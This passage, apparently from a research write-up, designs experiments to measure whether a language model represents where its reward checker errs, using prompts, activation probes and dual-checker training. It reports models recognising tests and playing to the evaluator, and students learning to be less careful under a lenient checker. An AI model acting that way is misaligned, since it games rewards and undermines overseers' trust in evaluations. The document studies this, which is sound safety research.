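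Any capable model that reads a list of A's mistakes will probably represent some of what it has read. A positive D might therefore show only that the student can form a representation of its checker from evidence in the prompt, not that it already had one. This objection is strongest when the prompt marks the mistakes. Leaving out the marks weakens the objection, but the experimenter still supplies the evidence and, by placing it just before the question, suggests that it matters.

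Stating facts about a grader in the prompt can also distort behaviour. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised a stated preference as a test and acted on what they thought the evaluator wanted. Partly to avoid this, the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training. Their method creates the belief but does not teach the model to act on it. Early and late checkpoints trained on the same documents responded very differently, which suggests that the response depends on the checkpoint as well as the documents.

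A similar comparison is possible with activations. In the Olmo models that Heidari and colleagues tested, the directions for evaluation hardly changed between successive stages of post-training (cosine at least 0.998), but steering along them had a larger effect at each stage. If students read the same record and have a similar D but behave differently, that would suggest they use the information differently.

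To find out what a student represents without being told, the experimenter can take a direction from explicit prompts and look for it in other contexts. Anthropic took directions from short sentences about grading and applied them to ordinary coding episodes from training. The readings were higher in episodes where a separate method, which translates activations into text, also found signs that the model was aware of a grader. Similarly, a probe trained on explicit records could test a student that has worked under A but never read a description of A.

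The cleanest test is to train one student under both checkers. Each training prompt would say only "Checker 1" or "Checker 2", and the student would be rewarded according to that checker's verdicts. After training, the experimenter would swap the names on new items and calculate D. The prompts never describe the checkers, so the student could learn where each one errs only from the rewards. It might learn only that guessing in chemistry earns reward under Checker 1, but that would be enough to make it less careful under Checker 1.
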